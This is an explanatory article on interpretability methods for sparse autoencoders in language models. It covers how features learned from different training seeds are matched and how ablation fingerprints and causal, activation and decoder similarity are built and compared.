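# Ablation fingerprints: testing whether two learned features do the same job in a language model

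## What does it mean for two learned features to do the same job?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One widely used tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the model's internal state into thousands of simpler parts called features, many of which a person can describe in a phrase. But training a second SAE on the same model produces a different set of features. Someone who has studied a feature in one SAE may then want to know whether the other SAE contains it too, and the answer depends on what counts as the same feature.

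### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token, using information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "bank" can carry the information that the previous word was "river". The vector at one token after one layer is called an activation vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into next-token probabilities that add up to one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) includes "The city of Paris is located in the country of" among its test prompts. A model that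 completes this prompt correctly gives "France" a high logit, and therefore a high probability.

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because each tends to be high in many unrelated contexts. An SAE therefore approximates the whole vector as a sum of contributions from features, plus a constant vector. Its encoder computes a nonnegative activation strength for each feature, which is zero for most features at any given token. Its decoder stores one fixed vector for each feature, called the decoder direction. A feature's contribution at a token is its activation strength times its decoder direction. So a feature is a direction together with a rule for when, and how strongly, to add it. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one feature that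 is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes".

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the sum comes close to the original vector while few features are active. Some SAEs limit the number of active features by penalizing activation strengths. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the largest strengths at each token and set the rest to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses TopK SAEs that keep 64 strengths per token and have eight times as many features as the activation vector has numbers. The approximation can be rough. On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, these SAEs left about 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

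Researchers remove a feature to find out what it does, rather than where it appears. Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activation at every token and letting the later layers run on what remains. The effect of the ablation on one input is the change in the model's output, for instance in its logits. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, prefers ablation to other edits because it has no strength to tune, whereas amplifying a feature requires choosing by how much. A gentler variant, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), sets the activation strength to its average over a task. "Ablation" on its own means setting the strength to zero.

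### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose noticed that these researchers were assuming that a single correct decomposition exists and that an SAE will find it. If both assumptions hold, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary, whatever random weights they start from.

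Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same text in the same order and changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 12 in another, and the features have to be paired before they can be compared. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is one when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. An algorithm gave every feature exactly one partner in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the corresponding encoder vectors, which help determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine reached 0.7 in both.

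On Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, 30% of about 131,000 features passed. The dictionary described the output of one feedforward network, a component inside a layer. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features passed. Both figures come from the version that Paulo and Belrose (2026) published at the machine learning conference ICLR. The cosines on Pythia formed two clusters, one high and one low, so many of the features that failed were far from any counterpart. Adding training runs reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

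The leftover features were not all noise. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, scoring 0.865 out of a maximum of 1. The algorithm paired it with a feature that had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

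The share of features in common varies a great deal with the setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more features active at once, and more overlap after longer training. They also found more overlap between SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strengths than between TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of the penalty type, which is older, had found more than 90% of features in common, using smaller dictionaries on GPT-2.

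*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports the share of features that had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed: 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. It used the looser matching rule, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 under the one-to-one pairing that produces the most such matches and sets no condition on the encoder. The SAEs were trained on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector and does not predict next tokens. The largest dictionary allowed 64 active features per text and the smaller ones allowed 32, which may account for part of the drop in the match rate.

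Although the percentage of matched features falls, the number rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theory that a model's representations have one true set of features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. Paulo and Belrose drew nearly the opposite conclusion, calling a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. We can't tell which view is right from the share of matched directions, because many features would go unmatched whether a dictionary had recovered only some of the true features or had divided up the activations in its own way.

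At the low end, Borobia and colleagues found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched across seeds. They required each feature to be the other's nearest neighbor by decoder direction, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Their range includes pruned models, in which they had set some weights to zero, but Gemma 3 1B without pruning reached only 2.7%. The strict rule cannot fully explain these low rates, because it matched 50% to 80% of features between a model and a lightly pruned copy of it. Limited training data may be one reason, since these SAEs learned from 1.5 million tokens of text, compared with 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs.

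The small training set is the more likely cause, because longer training raised the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The starting weights may matter too. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when comparing with pruned copies, and if both SAEs started from the same random weights, that alone could produce much of the agreement. Paulo and Belrose raised the same doubt about an earlier study that matched features across neighboring layers of Gemma 2, after learning that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed.

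### Four meanings of "the same feature"

All of these percentages come from comparing vectors stored in the SAEs, which doesn't require checking which text the features were active on or how they affected the model's output. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* ("latent" is another word for a learned feature), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) list four things one could compare: decoder directions, patterns of activation, effects on the output, and descriptions in words. They add that these comparisons can give conflicting results.

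Two features with the same direction add the same thing to the activation whenever they are active, but they may be active on different texts. Suppose a model has a direction that makes "degrees" a likely next word. A feature with this direction in one dictionary is active in recipes, after "Heat the oven to 200", while a feature with the same direction in another dictionary is active in weather reports, after "Tomorrow it will reach 25". Their directions match perfectly, but no text activates both features, and removing the recipe feature would not change the model's predictions on weather reports.

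Suvorikova and colleagues prove that such pairs can exist even where the features reproduce the activation exactly. The data of Peng and colleagues contain a near example. A feature in their 512-feature dictionary and another in their 2,048-feature dictionary both point mostly along the direction for words that begin with "a", with weights of 0.91 and 0.92. The feature in the smaller dictionary is active on 96% of words that begin with "ab", but the one in the larger dictionary is active on only 24%, and a separate feature covers most of the "ab" words instead.

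Comparing activation strengths over a body of text would immediately distinguish the recipe feature from the weather feature, but the agreement it measures is often partial. In two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of features that both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method divides each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other dictionary. On stories about families, it matched almost 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second feature's activity. Activation patterns also don't show the direction of the vector each feature adds. Two features can be active on exactly the same tokens, equally strongly, and add vectors at right angles to each other.

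People read descriptions of features, and a language model usually writes them. Paulo and Belrose gave 40 samples of a feature's activations to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked for a short summary. For one pair of features with a cosine of 0.97, it produced similar descriptions, as we would hope: "adverbs that express frequency" and "adverbs indicating frequency". But these summaries are coarse, and a summarizer could easily label both the recipe feature and the weather feature "numbers before the word degrees". They are also based only on where a feature is active, and Hoang and colleagues warn that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output.

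The remaining sense, that removing either feature has the same effect, is closest to the ordinary meaning of "doing the same job". Comparing the features' directions doesn't settle whether their effects match, because the later layers transform whatever a feature adds. Suvorikova and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the later layers act linearly. In that case, two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers cancel the large component they share and pass on only the small one in which they differ. Directions at right angles can also have identical effects if the later layers map both to the same change in the output.

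Some evidence suggests that the gap between direction and effect matters outside constructed cases. Borobia and colleagues ablated the 100 features with the closest matches in a pruned model's dictionary, and the 100 with the worst, and found that both groups changed the output by about the same amount. That experiment measured only the size of the effects. Li tested whether matched features have the same effect in vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs did by his criterion, depending on the setting.

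### The ablation fingerprint

Ablating a feature on one input is weak evidence about its job. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in many different contexts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in the logits each time. They found that few features pushed the logits in one consistent direction. For example, in one of their tasks, the prompt contains a random string of words followed by a target word, later repeats the string, and the model has to produce the target again. A feature that helps with this copying supports a different word in every prompt, so its effects are spread across the vocabulary even though its role stays the same. Comparing two features therefore requires testing them on many inputs, using the same inputs for both.

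An ablation fingerprint records the effects of ablating one feature over a fixed set of inputs and output measures, so that the feature can be compared with another. A researcher chooses the inputs and the measures (such as the logits at the last token), runs the model on each input with and without the feature, and records the differences. "Ablation fingerprint" is a working name; published papers refer to a feature's effects, or to causal similarity between two features.

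In the oven example, the recipe feature's fingerprint has nonzero entries for recipes and zeros for weather reports, and the weather feature's has the reverse, so the fingerprints differ even though the directions agree. Fingerprints reflect differences in activation because removing a feature has no effect on inputs where it is inactive. They reflect differences in direction only as far as those differences change the model's output, which can't be determined from directions or activation patterns alone. Unlike a description, which summarizes the text on which a feature is active, a fingerprint records how the model's output changes without the feature. It covers only the chosen inputs, however, so two features whose fingerprints agree on recipes and forecasts could still have different effects on legal contracts. Even close agreement does not establish functional equivalence, the stronger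 claim that both features play the same part in the model's computation.

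## How is the ablation fingerprint of one feature built?

To build a fingerprint, a researcher chooses which inputs and tokens to use, exactly what to subtract, and what to record about the output. Different choices can produce very different fingerprints for the same feature.

### Removing a feature at one token

Many of the inputs should activate the feature. Random text seldom activates rare features, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. Hoang and colleagues kept up to 64 inputs per feature, all with the feature active at the token they studied. They made no claims about features with fewer than eight measurable effects.

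The model processes an input up to the SAE's layer, which gives an activation vector *h* at the chosen token. With *a* for the feature's activation strength there and *d* for its decoder direction, the ablation gives:

*h′* = *h* − *a d*

For example, in two dimensions, if *h* is (5, 2), the strength is 3 and the direction is (1, 0), then *h′* is (5, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (2, 2). The later layers then run on *h′* instead of *h*.

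This subtraction leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The original activation *h* is the SAE's reconstruction *r* plus an error *e*, so removing the feature from *r* and then adding *e* back also gives *h* − *a d*. Feeding *r* − *a d* to the later layers and comparing the result with the untouched model would be a mistake, because the difference would also include the effect of losing *e*. That effect can be much larger than one feature's contribution when the reconstruction is poor.

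Hoang and colleagues avoid the problem differently when they measure effects. They use the reconstruction in both runs, comparing *r* with *r* − *a d*, so the error is missing from both. The two methods subtract the same vector but can give different effects, because the later layers are nonlinear and their response depends on the rest of the activation. Keeping the error seems better for comparing features from two dictionaries, because both features are then removed from the same original model. Two SAEs have different reconstructions, so using those would give each feature a different starting point.

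Basic ablation subtracts the feature's contribution at every token. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, and Hoang and colleagues subtract it at a single token per input, which makes it clearer where an effect comes from. But later layers pass information from each token to the ones after it, so the effect may spread to later tokens. Noël compared the change in the model's prediction at the ablated token with the change three tokens later in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The later change was typically 38% as large as the immediate one for features from layer 5, compared with 2% for features from layer 24. A fingerprint that covers only the ablated token would therefore miss much more of the effect of an early-layer feature than of a late-layer one.

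### Projecting out the direction, or using the mean

Some researchers use projection, which sets the activation's whole component along *d* to zero instead of removing only one feature's contribution. In the example above, projection turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), while ablation turns it into (2, 2). The extra 2 that projection removes came from other features with overlapping directions, the SAE's constant vector or the reconstruction error.

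Projection also doesn't use the encoder, so it changes the activation even where the feature is inactive. The recipe feature and the weather feature, for example, share a direction but are active on different texts. Projecting out that direction would give them identical fingerprints on any given set of inputs. We need ablation to test the effect of a feature, including when that effect occurs, rather than the effect of its direction alone.

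Mean ablation, the gentler variant, sets the strength to its average *m*, so it subtracts (*a* − *m*) *d*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 2. Mean ablation lowers the strength by 2 where the feature is active and, if applied everywhere, raises it by 2 where the feature is inactive. The fingerprint can then have nonzero entries for inputs that don't activate the feature.

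The advantage of using the mean is that the result doesn't depend on whether a dictionary puts the fixed part of a contribution in the feature or in its constant vector. Suppose a feature's strength alternates between 4 and 6 in one dictionary. Another dictionary could represent the same thing with a strength that alternates between 0 and 2, by moving the fixed part into its constant vector. Zero ablation removes much more in the first case than in the second, but mean ablation makes the same change in both. Because zero ablation measures the effect of the whole contribution and mean ablation measures only the effect of its variation, fingerprints made with different methods shouldn't be compared.

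### What to record about the output

A common choice is to summarize each ablation with one number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *pᵢ* before the ablation and *qᵢ* after it, then

KL = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL is zero when the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

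Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. One ablation lowers the first logit by 1. Another raises only the third, by about 1.4.

| | Logits | Probabilities | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | |
| First logit falls | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0.12 |
| Third logit rises | 2, 1, 1.4 | 52%, 19%, 29% | 0.12 |

The KL is the same for both features, although one was supporting the first token and the other was suppressing the third. KL also doesn't distinguish helping a prediction from hurting it, since it is positive either way. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablating a feature made the model's top token more likely.

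The full list of logit changes keeps this information. For the two ablations in the table, the lists are (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.4). Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so (−1, 0, 0) has the same effect as (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average change from every entry turns both into the same list.

A bigger drawback is size, since each list of logit changes has an entry for every one of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary. Hoang and colleagues instead store the change in the model's final vector, which has only 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B. A fixed matrix then turns this vector into logits. Because the matrix is linear, it also turns the change in the vector into the change in the logits, so they can compute the lengths and cosines of logit changes exactly without writing out the full list. In a check on eight features, the cosines from the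 two methods agreed to within one part in ten million. Gemma 2 squashes its logits slightly before using them, but the stored vectors describe the logits before this step. Single entries differed from the squashed version by as much as 1.44.

A researcher who cares about one behavior may prefer a few task scores. Hoang and colleagues tested a task in which the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model has to give the right label for a new list of words. Ablating nine features from a TopK dictionary together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had answered correctly before. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the first nine matter to the task, but accuracy doesn't show what the model answered when it was wrong.

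Task scores can also miss side effects. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared a standard SAE with a new type whose features respond less to the length of the activation vector. They ablated the features that best predicted a concept and split the resulting logit change into an intended part, on the target concept, and a collateral part. The intended effects were comparable, but as they ablated more features, the ratio of intended to collateral change rose from 8.4 to 21.8 with the new type and fell from 5.6 to 1.4 with the standard one. A score for the target concept alone would have made the two look about equally good. They ablated groups of features, but a fingerprint of one feature could miss side effects in the same way if it used only task scores.

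The crudest fingerprint records only whether the model's top token changed. This happened in 1.7% to 11.0% of Noël's measurements, depending on the dictionary, so the fingerprint would be mostly zeros. Its advantage over KL is that top-token changes are less correlated with how strongly a feature's direction feeds straight into the logits (0.10, compared with 0.30 for KL). Noël recommends reporting both measures, but notes that part of this gap may arise because top-token changes are rare.

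The last option is to record activations in a later layer rather than the output. At the ablated layer, the change is just −*a d*, so recording there would only compare the features' directions and strengths. Each further layer adds some of the model's own processing. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature with scattered effects on the logits may still cause a simple change close to the SAE, and that measuring layer by layer could show where the scattering begins. But an internal change may never reach the output, for example if later layers compensate for it. The output is therefore the natural place to measure if the question is whether two features do the same job for the model's predictions.

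### A comparison of output measures

One direct comparison of how much this choice matters in practice comes from *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which looks for the parts of a network that store the variables of a hypothesized algorithm. *PLOT* does not match SAE features or ablate anything, but its records of output changes, called effect signatures, are built much like fingerprints.

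In their test on Gemma 2 2B, a prompt mentions that a banana is yellow, asks what color a banana is, and offers four lettered answers. The hypothesized algorithm finds the position of the right color and then reads off its letter. To locate these two variables, the position and the letter, the researchers copied part of the model's activation from one prompt into another and recorded how the output changed. They then used a method called optimal transport to find parts whose effects resembled the changes that the algorithm predicts. The final score was the share of new prompt pairs on which copying the selected parts produced the letter that the algorithm predicted.

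They compared three signatures. The default averaged the logits of the 26 capital letters over each of three kinds of prompt pair, giving 78 numbers. The other two used the whole vocabulary but kept only one number for each of 200 prompt pairs. One was based on KL divergence, and the other was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

When the search first picked a layer and then looked for groups of neurons within it, the signatures did about equally well: 86.2% for KL, 84.4% for total variation and 83.3% for the letter logits. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was about five points for the letter logits. But when the search covered all layers at once, the letter logits scored 59.6% and KL scored 0.9%. The gap was smaller, 83.8% to 48.4%, in a version that grouped activations along their main directions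 of variation rather than by neuron.

One possible explanation is that KL can't distinguish a swap that changes the answer letter from one that disrupts the output in another way, and a search over all layers includes many more swaps of the second kind. We can't be sure, because Chang and colleagues changed the vocabulary, the measure and the averaging at once. Still, a signature that works well among a few plausible candidates can fail in a wider search, such as matching features across whole dictionaries.

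### Which token to measure at

A feature is usually active at many tokens, so researchers who want one number per feature have to pick one token. They usually pick the one where the activation strength is highest. Noël noticed that this choice depends on the SAE, because its encoder computes the activation strength. If a researcher measures a feature and its counterpart in another dictionary, each at its own strongest token, the two effects may come from different places in different texts.

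To see how often this happens, Noël compared six SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on Gemma 2, all from the same layer. In a typical SAE, half of the features were active at more than about 100 tokens of the test text. Noël paired features from different SAEs that were each other's nearest neighbor by decoder direction. The two features in a pair had the same strongest token only 30% to 48% of the time, depending on which SAEs were compared. In two comparisons that Noël examined more closely, the rates were still only 60% and 52% for pairs with a cosine above 0.9.

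These pairs may contain features that really do differ, so Noël also ran a controlled experiment. Six TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B started from the same random weights and learned from the same 12 million tokens. One followed the ordinary procedure and each of the others changed one thing:

- holding the decoder directions close to their starting values, at a cosine of 0.80
- holding them closer still, at 0.90
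- using a learning rate ten times lower
- allowing 41 active features per token instead of 82
- presenting the text in a different order

Since feature 12 has the same starting direction in all six SAEs, Noël treated it as the same feature throughout. On 384 passages of 512 tokens each, two of these SAEs agreed on a feature's strongest token 13.9% of the time. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5%. The same experiment on Gemma 3 1B gave 11.3%. Increasing the test set from 96 to 1,536 passages reduced agreement on Gemma 2 2B from 18.1% to 10.0%, because the larger set offered more tokens to disagree about.

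In the SAE with the ordinary procedure, the median cosine between a feature's final direction and its starting direction was only 0.231. Some features with the same number may well have become different features by the end of training, despite their shared starting point. That would lower the agreement for a reason unrelated to the choice of token.

The more important question is how the choice of token changes the measured effects. Noël recorded the KL for each feature in each SAE at up to six tokens and split the variance into parts. One part reflects features that have larger effects in every SAE, and another reflects SAEs whose features all have larger effects. The part of interest is the interaction, which covers patterns the first two cannot explain, such as feature A having a large effect in one SAE and a small one in another while feature B has the reverse. A researcher would normally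 conclude from such a pattern that these features do different things in different SAEs.

| Share of variance from the feature-by-dictionary interaction | Each SAE's own strongest tokens | Same tokens for all six SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (93 features) | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B (53 features) | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Measuring all six at the same tokens removed most or all of the apparent disagreement. The 0.0% means the amount was too small to detect, since the method can produce slightly negative estimates and Noël sets these to zero. In an earlier draft, Noël had concluded from the uncontrolled measurements that a feature's causal importance doesn't belong to the feature at all, but he withdrew that claim after this result.

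For the shared tokens, Noël used only those where the feature was active in all six SAEs, and preferred tokens where even the lowest of the six strengths was high. This rule could favor tokens on which the SAEs happen to agree, so Noël also tried a second rule, which took each SAE's strongest tokens and kept those where all six were active. The interaction stayed at 0.0% on Gemma 2 2B but was 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so the improvement on the smaller model depends partly on the rule. Many features were also excluded because they had too few shared tokens, and the choice of token appears to matter even more for those features.

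In an earlier analysis of Gemma 2 2B, 67.4% of the variance in KL came from differences between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. A token's position in the passage and the feature's activation strength there explained almost none of this variation. We therefore can't pick one typical token or correct for having picked an unusual one, so we need to measure each feature at many tokens.

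Fingerprints already use the same inputs for both features, which solves the problem as long as the tokens are the same too. Each fingerprint should cover the tokens where either feature is active, with a zero wherever its own feature is inactive. Noël's rule, which requires both features to be active at every token, makes sense for asking whether they have the same effect when active. I would not adopt it for fingerprints, because it would leave no tokens for comparing the recipe feature with the weather feature, and when two features overlap only partly, it would discard the inputs that distinguish them.

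### What else to report

Noël looked at five published papers that ablate single features. Four do not report which token they used, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. The remedy is a short reporting protocol that begins with the tokens used and the number per feature.

Under the protocol, researchers also divide each effect by the length of the vector they subtracted. Features that activate more often tend to have longer contribution vectors, with a median length of 14.76 for the most common tenth of features and 3.60 for the rarest. Dividing by length can therefore reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained dictionary with features of similar frequency in an untrained, random one. The trained features' effects were 0.68 times as large as the random features' by raw KL, but 1.69 times as large after dividing by length. The samples were small, with 40 features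 against 35, but both differences were statistically significant.

Dividing by length doesn't fully correct for size, however, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. In the three-token example, lowering the first logit by 0.5 instead of 1 reduces the KL to a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.03. Larger subtractions therefore still tend to get higher scores. Correcting for size can also remove useful information, since a feature that contributes twice as much may be more important in the model. Storing the raw effect along with the length of the subtracted vector takes only one extra number per token and allows comparisons with or without the correction.

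Special tokens need separate treatment. The marker at the start of a sequence produces an unusual activation that SAEs reconstruct badly and that can dominate any average that includes it. Including this position changed the share of variance that one Gemma Scope dictionary explained from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than guessing the mean. Noël states that the handling of special tokens can reverse a comparison of effects, as dividing by length can, but works through a reversal only for dividing by length. The evidence given for special tokens is this change in reconstruction quality.

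The protocol's last step is to report how results vary with how the SAE was trained. When Noël compared the four SAEs that could freely learn their decoder directions with the two that could not, the advantage in effect size ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 2.3, depending on the pair. These results come from one author's experiments on two Gemma models with small SAEs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The token problem is well supported, since it also appears in the dictionaries Google trained.

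### Do a feature's effects point in the same direction?

We can average a feature's logit changes over many inputs into one vector that describes what the feature does, but only if the changes are similar across inputs. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to check this. It divides each vector of logit changes by its length, leaving only its direction, and then computes the cosine between the directions for every pair of inputs.

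If the average cosine is at least 0.8, the method classifies the feature as having one shared direction. Otherwise, it checks for other patterns in a fixed order. The effects may lie along one line but point both ways, so that removing the feature raises certain logits on some inputs and lowers them on others. They may fall into several groups, each with its own direction. Or they may vary within a few dimensions, either as a whole or around an average. If a feature fits none of these patterns, the method labels it as scattered over many dimensions, or leaves it unlabeled if the evidence for that is unclear.

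The researchers applied this to three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. One set of features came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word, following a made-up rule or translating in a given format. These features were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The other set came from a search for features that control which country the model associates with a city. The table shows totals across the three SAEs. It leaves out country features with too few measurable effects and counts a feature from the first set once for each task for which it was selected.

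| Pattern of effects | Prompt-dependent tasks | City–country facts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
| One line, both ways | 0 | 14 |
| Several groups | 0 | 12 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Scattered | 74 | 2,589 |
| No label | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

The effects of removing a feature very rarely share a single direction, even when the feature is tied to a stable fact. About 19% of the country features had effects within a few dimensions, from 14% in the SAE trained with a penalty on activation strengths to 36% in the TopK SAE. Removing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on what kind of word fits. Scattered effects are expected in the copying tasks because the word to be copied changes with the prompt.

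More than half the features got no label, but their effects aren't necessarily scattered. The cutoffs are conventions, and a feature with an average cosine of 0.75 fails the test for a shared direction even though its effects are fairly consistent. The features were also chosen for their roles in particular tasks, on one layer of one model, so the percentages don't describe a whole dictionary.

Averaging loses more when the effects point in more varied directions. The mean of *n* unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of *c* has a length of √((1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*). With 64 inputs and an average cosine of 0.8, the mean keeps about 90% of the length, so it is a reasonable summary. It keeps 34% at a cosine of 0.1 and only 12.5% at zero. If half the effects point one way along a line and half point the opposite way, they cancel completely, and the feature appears to do nothing. If the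 effects fall into groups, one could average within each group, but judging by the table, this would rarely help.

Another problem with averaging the raw effects, without dividing them by their lengths, is that one large effect can dominate. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a feature whose effects have sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. The last effect would almost entirely determine the average, even though it comes from a single input.

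Averages can also make different features look the same. Suppose that removing feature A lowers the logit of "apple" on the first prompt and the logit of "car" on the second, while removing feature B lowers "car" on the first and "apple" on the second, all by the same amount. Averaged over the two prompts, removing either feature lowers each word's logit by half that amount, even though the effects differ on each prompt. A fingerprint should therefore store the effects on each input separately, with the inputs in the same order for every feature. With 64 inputs and 2,304 numbers per input, each feature's fingerprint contains about 147,000 numbers, which is manageable for a few thousand features but becomes a lot of data for a whole dictionary.

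## How are two fingerprints compared?

Two fingerprints recorded over the same inputs are two long lists of numbers, and researchers can score their similarity in several ways. The same pair of features can be similar by one score and different by another, so the right score depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### Three similarities

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures of similarity between features from two dictionaries trained on the same layer. Each measure is the cosine between two lists of numbers, and the measures differ only in which lists they compare. The cosine is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths.

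Decoder similarity uses the decoder directions *d*₁ and *d*₂. Activation similarity uses the activation strengths *a*₁ and *a*₂ at every token of a test set:

activation similarity = mean(*a*₁*a*₂) / √(mean(*a*₁²) × mean(*a*₂²))

Activation similarity is zero if the features are never active on the same token and one if their strengths are proportional everywhere. Unlike the formula for correlation, its formula doesn't subtract the average strengths first, so unrelated features can have a similarity above zero. If two unrelated features are each active on a random half of the tokens, always with a strength of 1, their activation similarity is 0.5. If each is active on a random 1% of tokens, it is 0.01.

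Causal similarity uses the effects of the two ablations, *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, which could be the logit changes on each input:

causal similarity = mean(*δ*₁ · *δ*₂) / √(mean(|*δ*₁|²) × mean(|*δ*₂|²))

Two fingerprints can be compared by taking the cosine between them, with each feature's effects on all inputs joined into one vector. The cosine ranges from −1, when the effects are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are the same apart from a positive constant factor.

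Decoder similarity and activation similarity can each be 1 while the other is 0, even when the features reproduce the activation exactly. To prove this, Suvorikova and colleagues imagine an activation vector that always points the same way but varies in length. One feature represents it when its length is at most 2, and another represents it when it is longer. The two features have the same direction but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. For the reverse case, they imagine an activation that is always an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, with a separate feature for each. These features are always active together and equally strongly, so their activation similarity is 1 even though their decoder similarity is 0.

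A feature can also have the right direction but never be active when it should be. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) raises this possibility for a toy model whose true features are known. Comparing directions by their cosine would not reveal the problem. If the feature is never active at all, its fingerprint contains only zeros, and its causal similarity to anything is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. To avoid such comparisons, Li tests only features that are active on at least eight images in each of two sets and whose effects are not vanishingly small.

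### How the three similarities are related

Suppose the later layers act linearly, so that one fixed matrix *J* turns any change in the activation into the resulting change in the output. Ablating feature 1 changes the activation by −*a*₁*d*₁, so its effect is *δ*₁ = −*a*₁*Jd*₁. The same holds for feature 2. Multiplying the two effects gives:

*δ*₁ · *δ*₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ (*Jd*₁ · *Jd*₂)

Only the strengths vary from token to token, so the mean of this product is mean(*a*₁*a*₂) × (*Jd*₁ · *Jd*₂). For the same reason, the mean of |*δ*₁|² is mean(*a*₁²) × |*Jd*₁|². Putting these into the formula for causal similarity gives the result that Suvorikova and colleagues prove:

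causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(*Jd*₁, *Jd*₂)

The last term is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. It measures how similarly the directions affect the output.

For example, suppose feature 1 has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens, and feature 2 has strengths of 1, 2 and 0. Their activation similarity is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their decoder similarity is 0.6. If the later layers keep only the first coordinate, the directions become 1 and 0.6, which have the same sign and therefore a cosine of 1. The formula gives a causal similarity of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The effects themselves are (−2, −1, 0) and (−0.6, −1.2, 0). Their dot product is 2.4 and the product of their lengths is 3, which also gives 0.8.

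Because a cosine can't exceed one, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity in the linear case. So features that are active on mostly different tokens can't have similar fingerprints, however similar their directions are. The formula doesn't include decoder similarity. Two nearly parallel directions with opposite effects can have a decoder similarity of 0.98 and a cosine of −1 at the output.

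The formula also helps to explain a low score. A causal similarity of 0.5 could come from features that have the same kind of effect but are active together on only some tokens (0.5 × 1), or from features that are always active together but whose effects only partly agree (1 × 0.5). We can distinguish these cases by measuring activation similarity separately.

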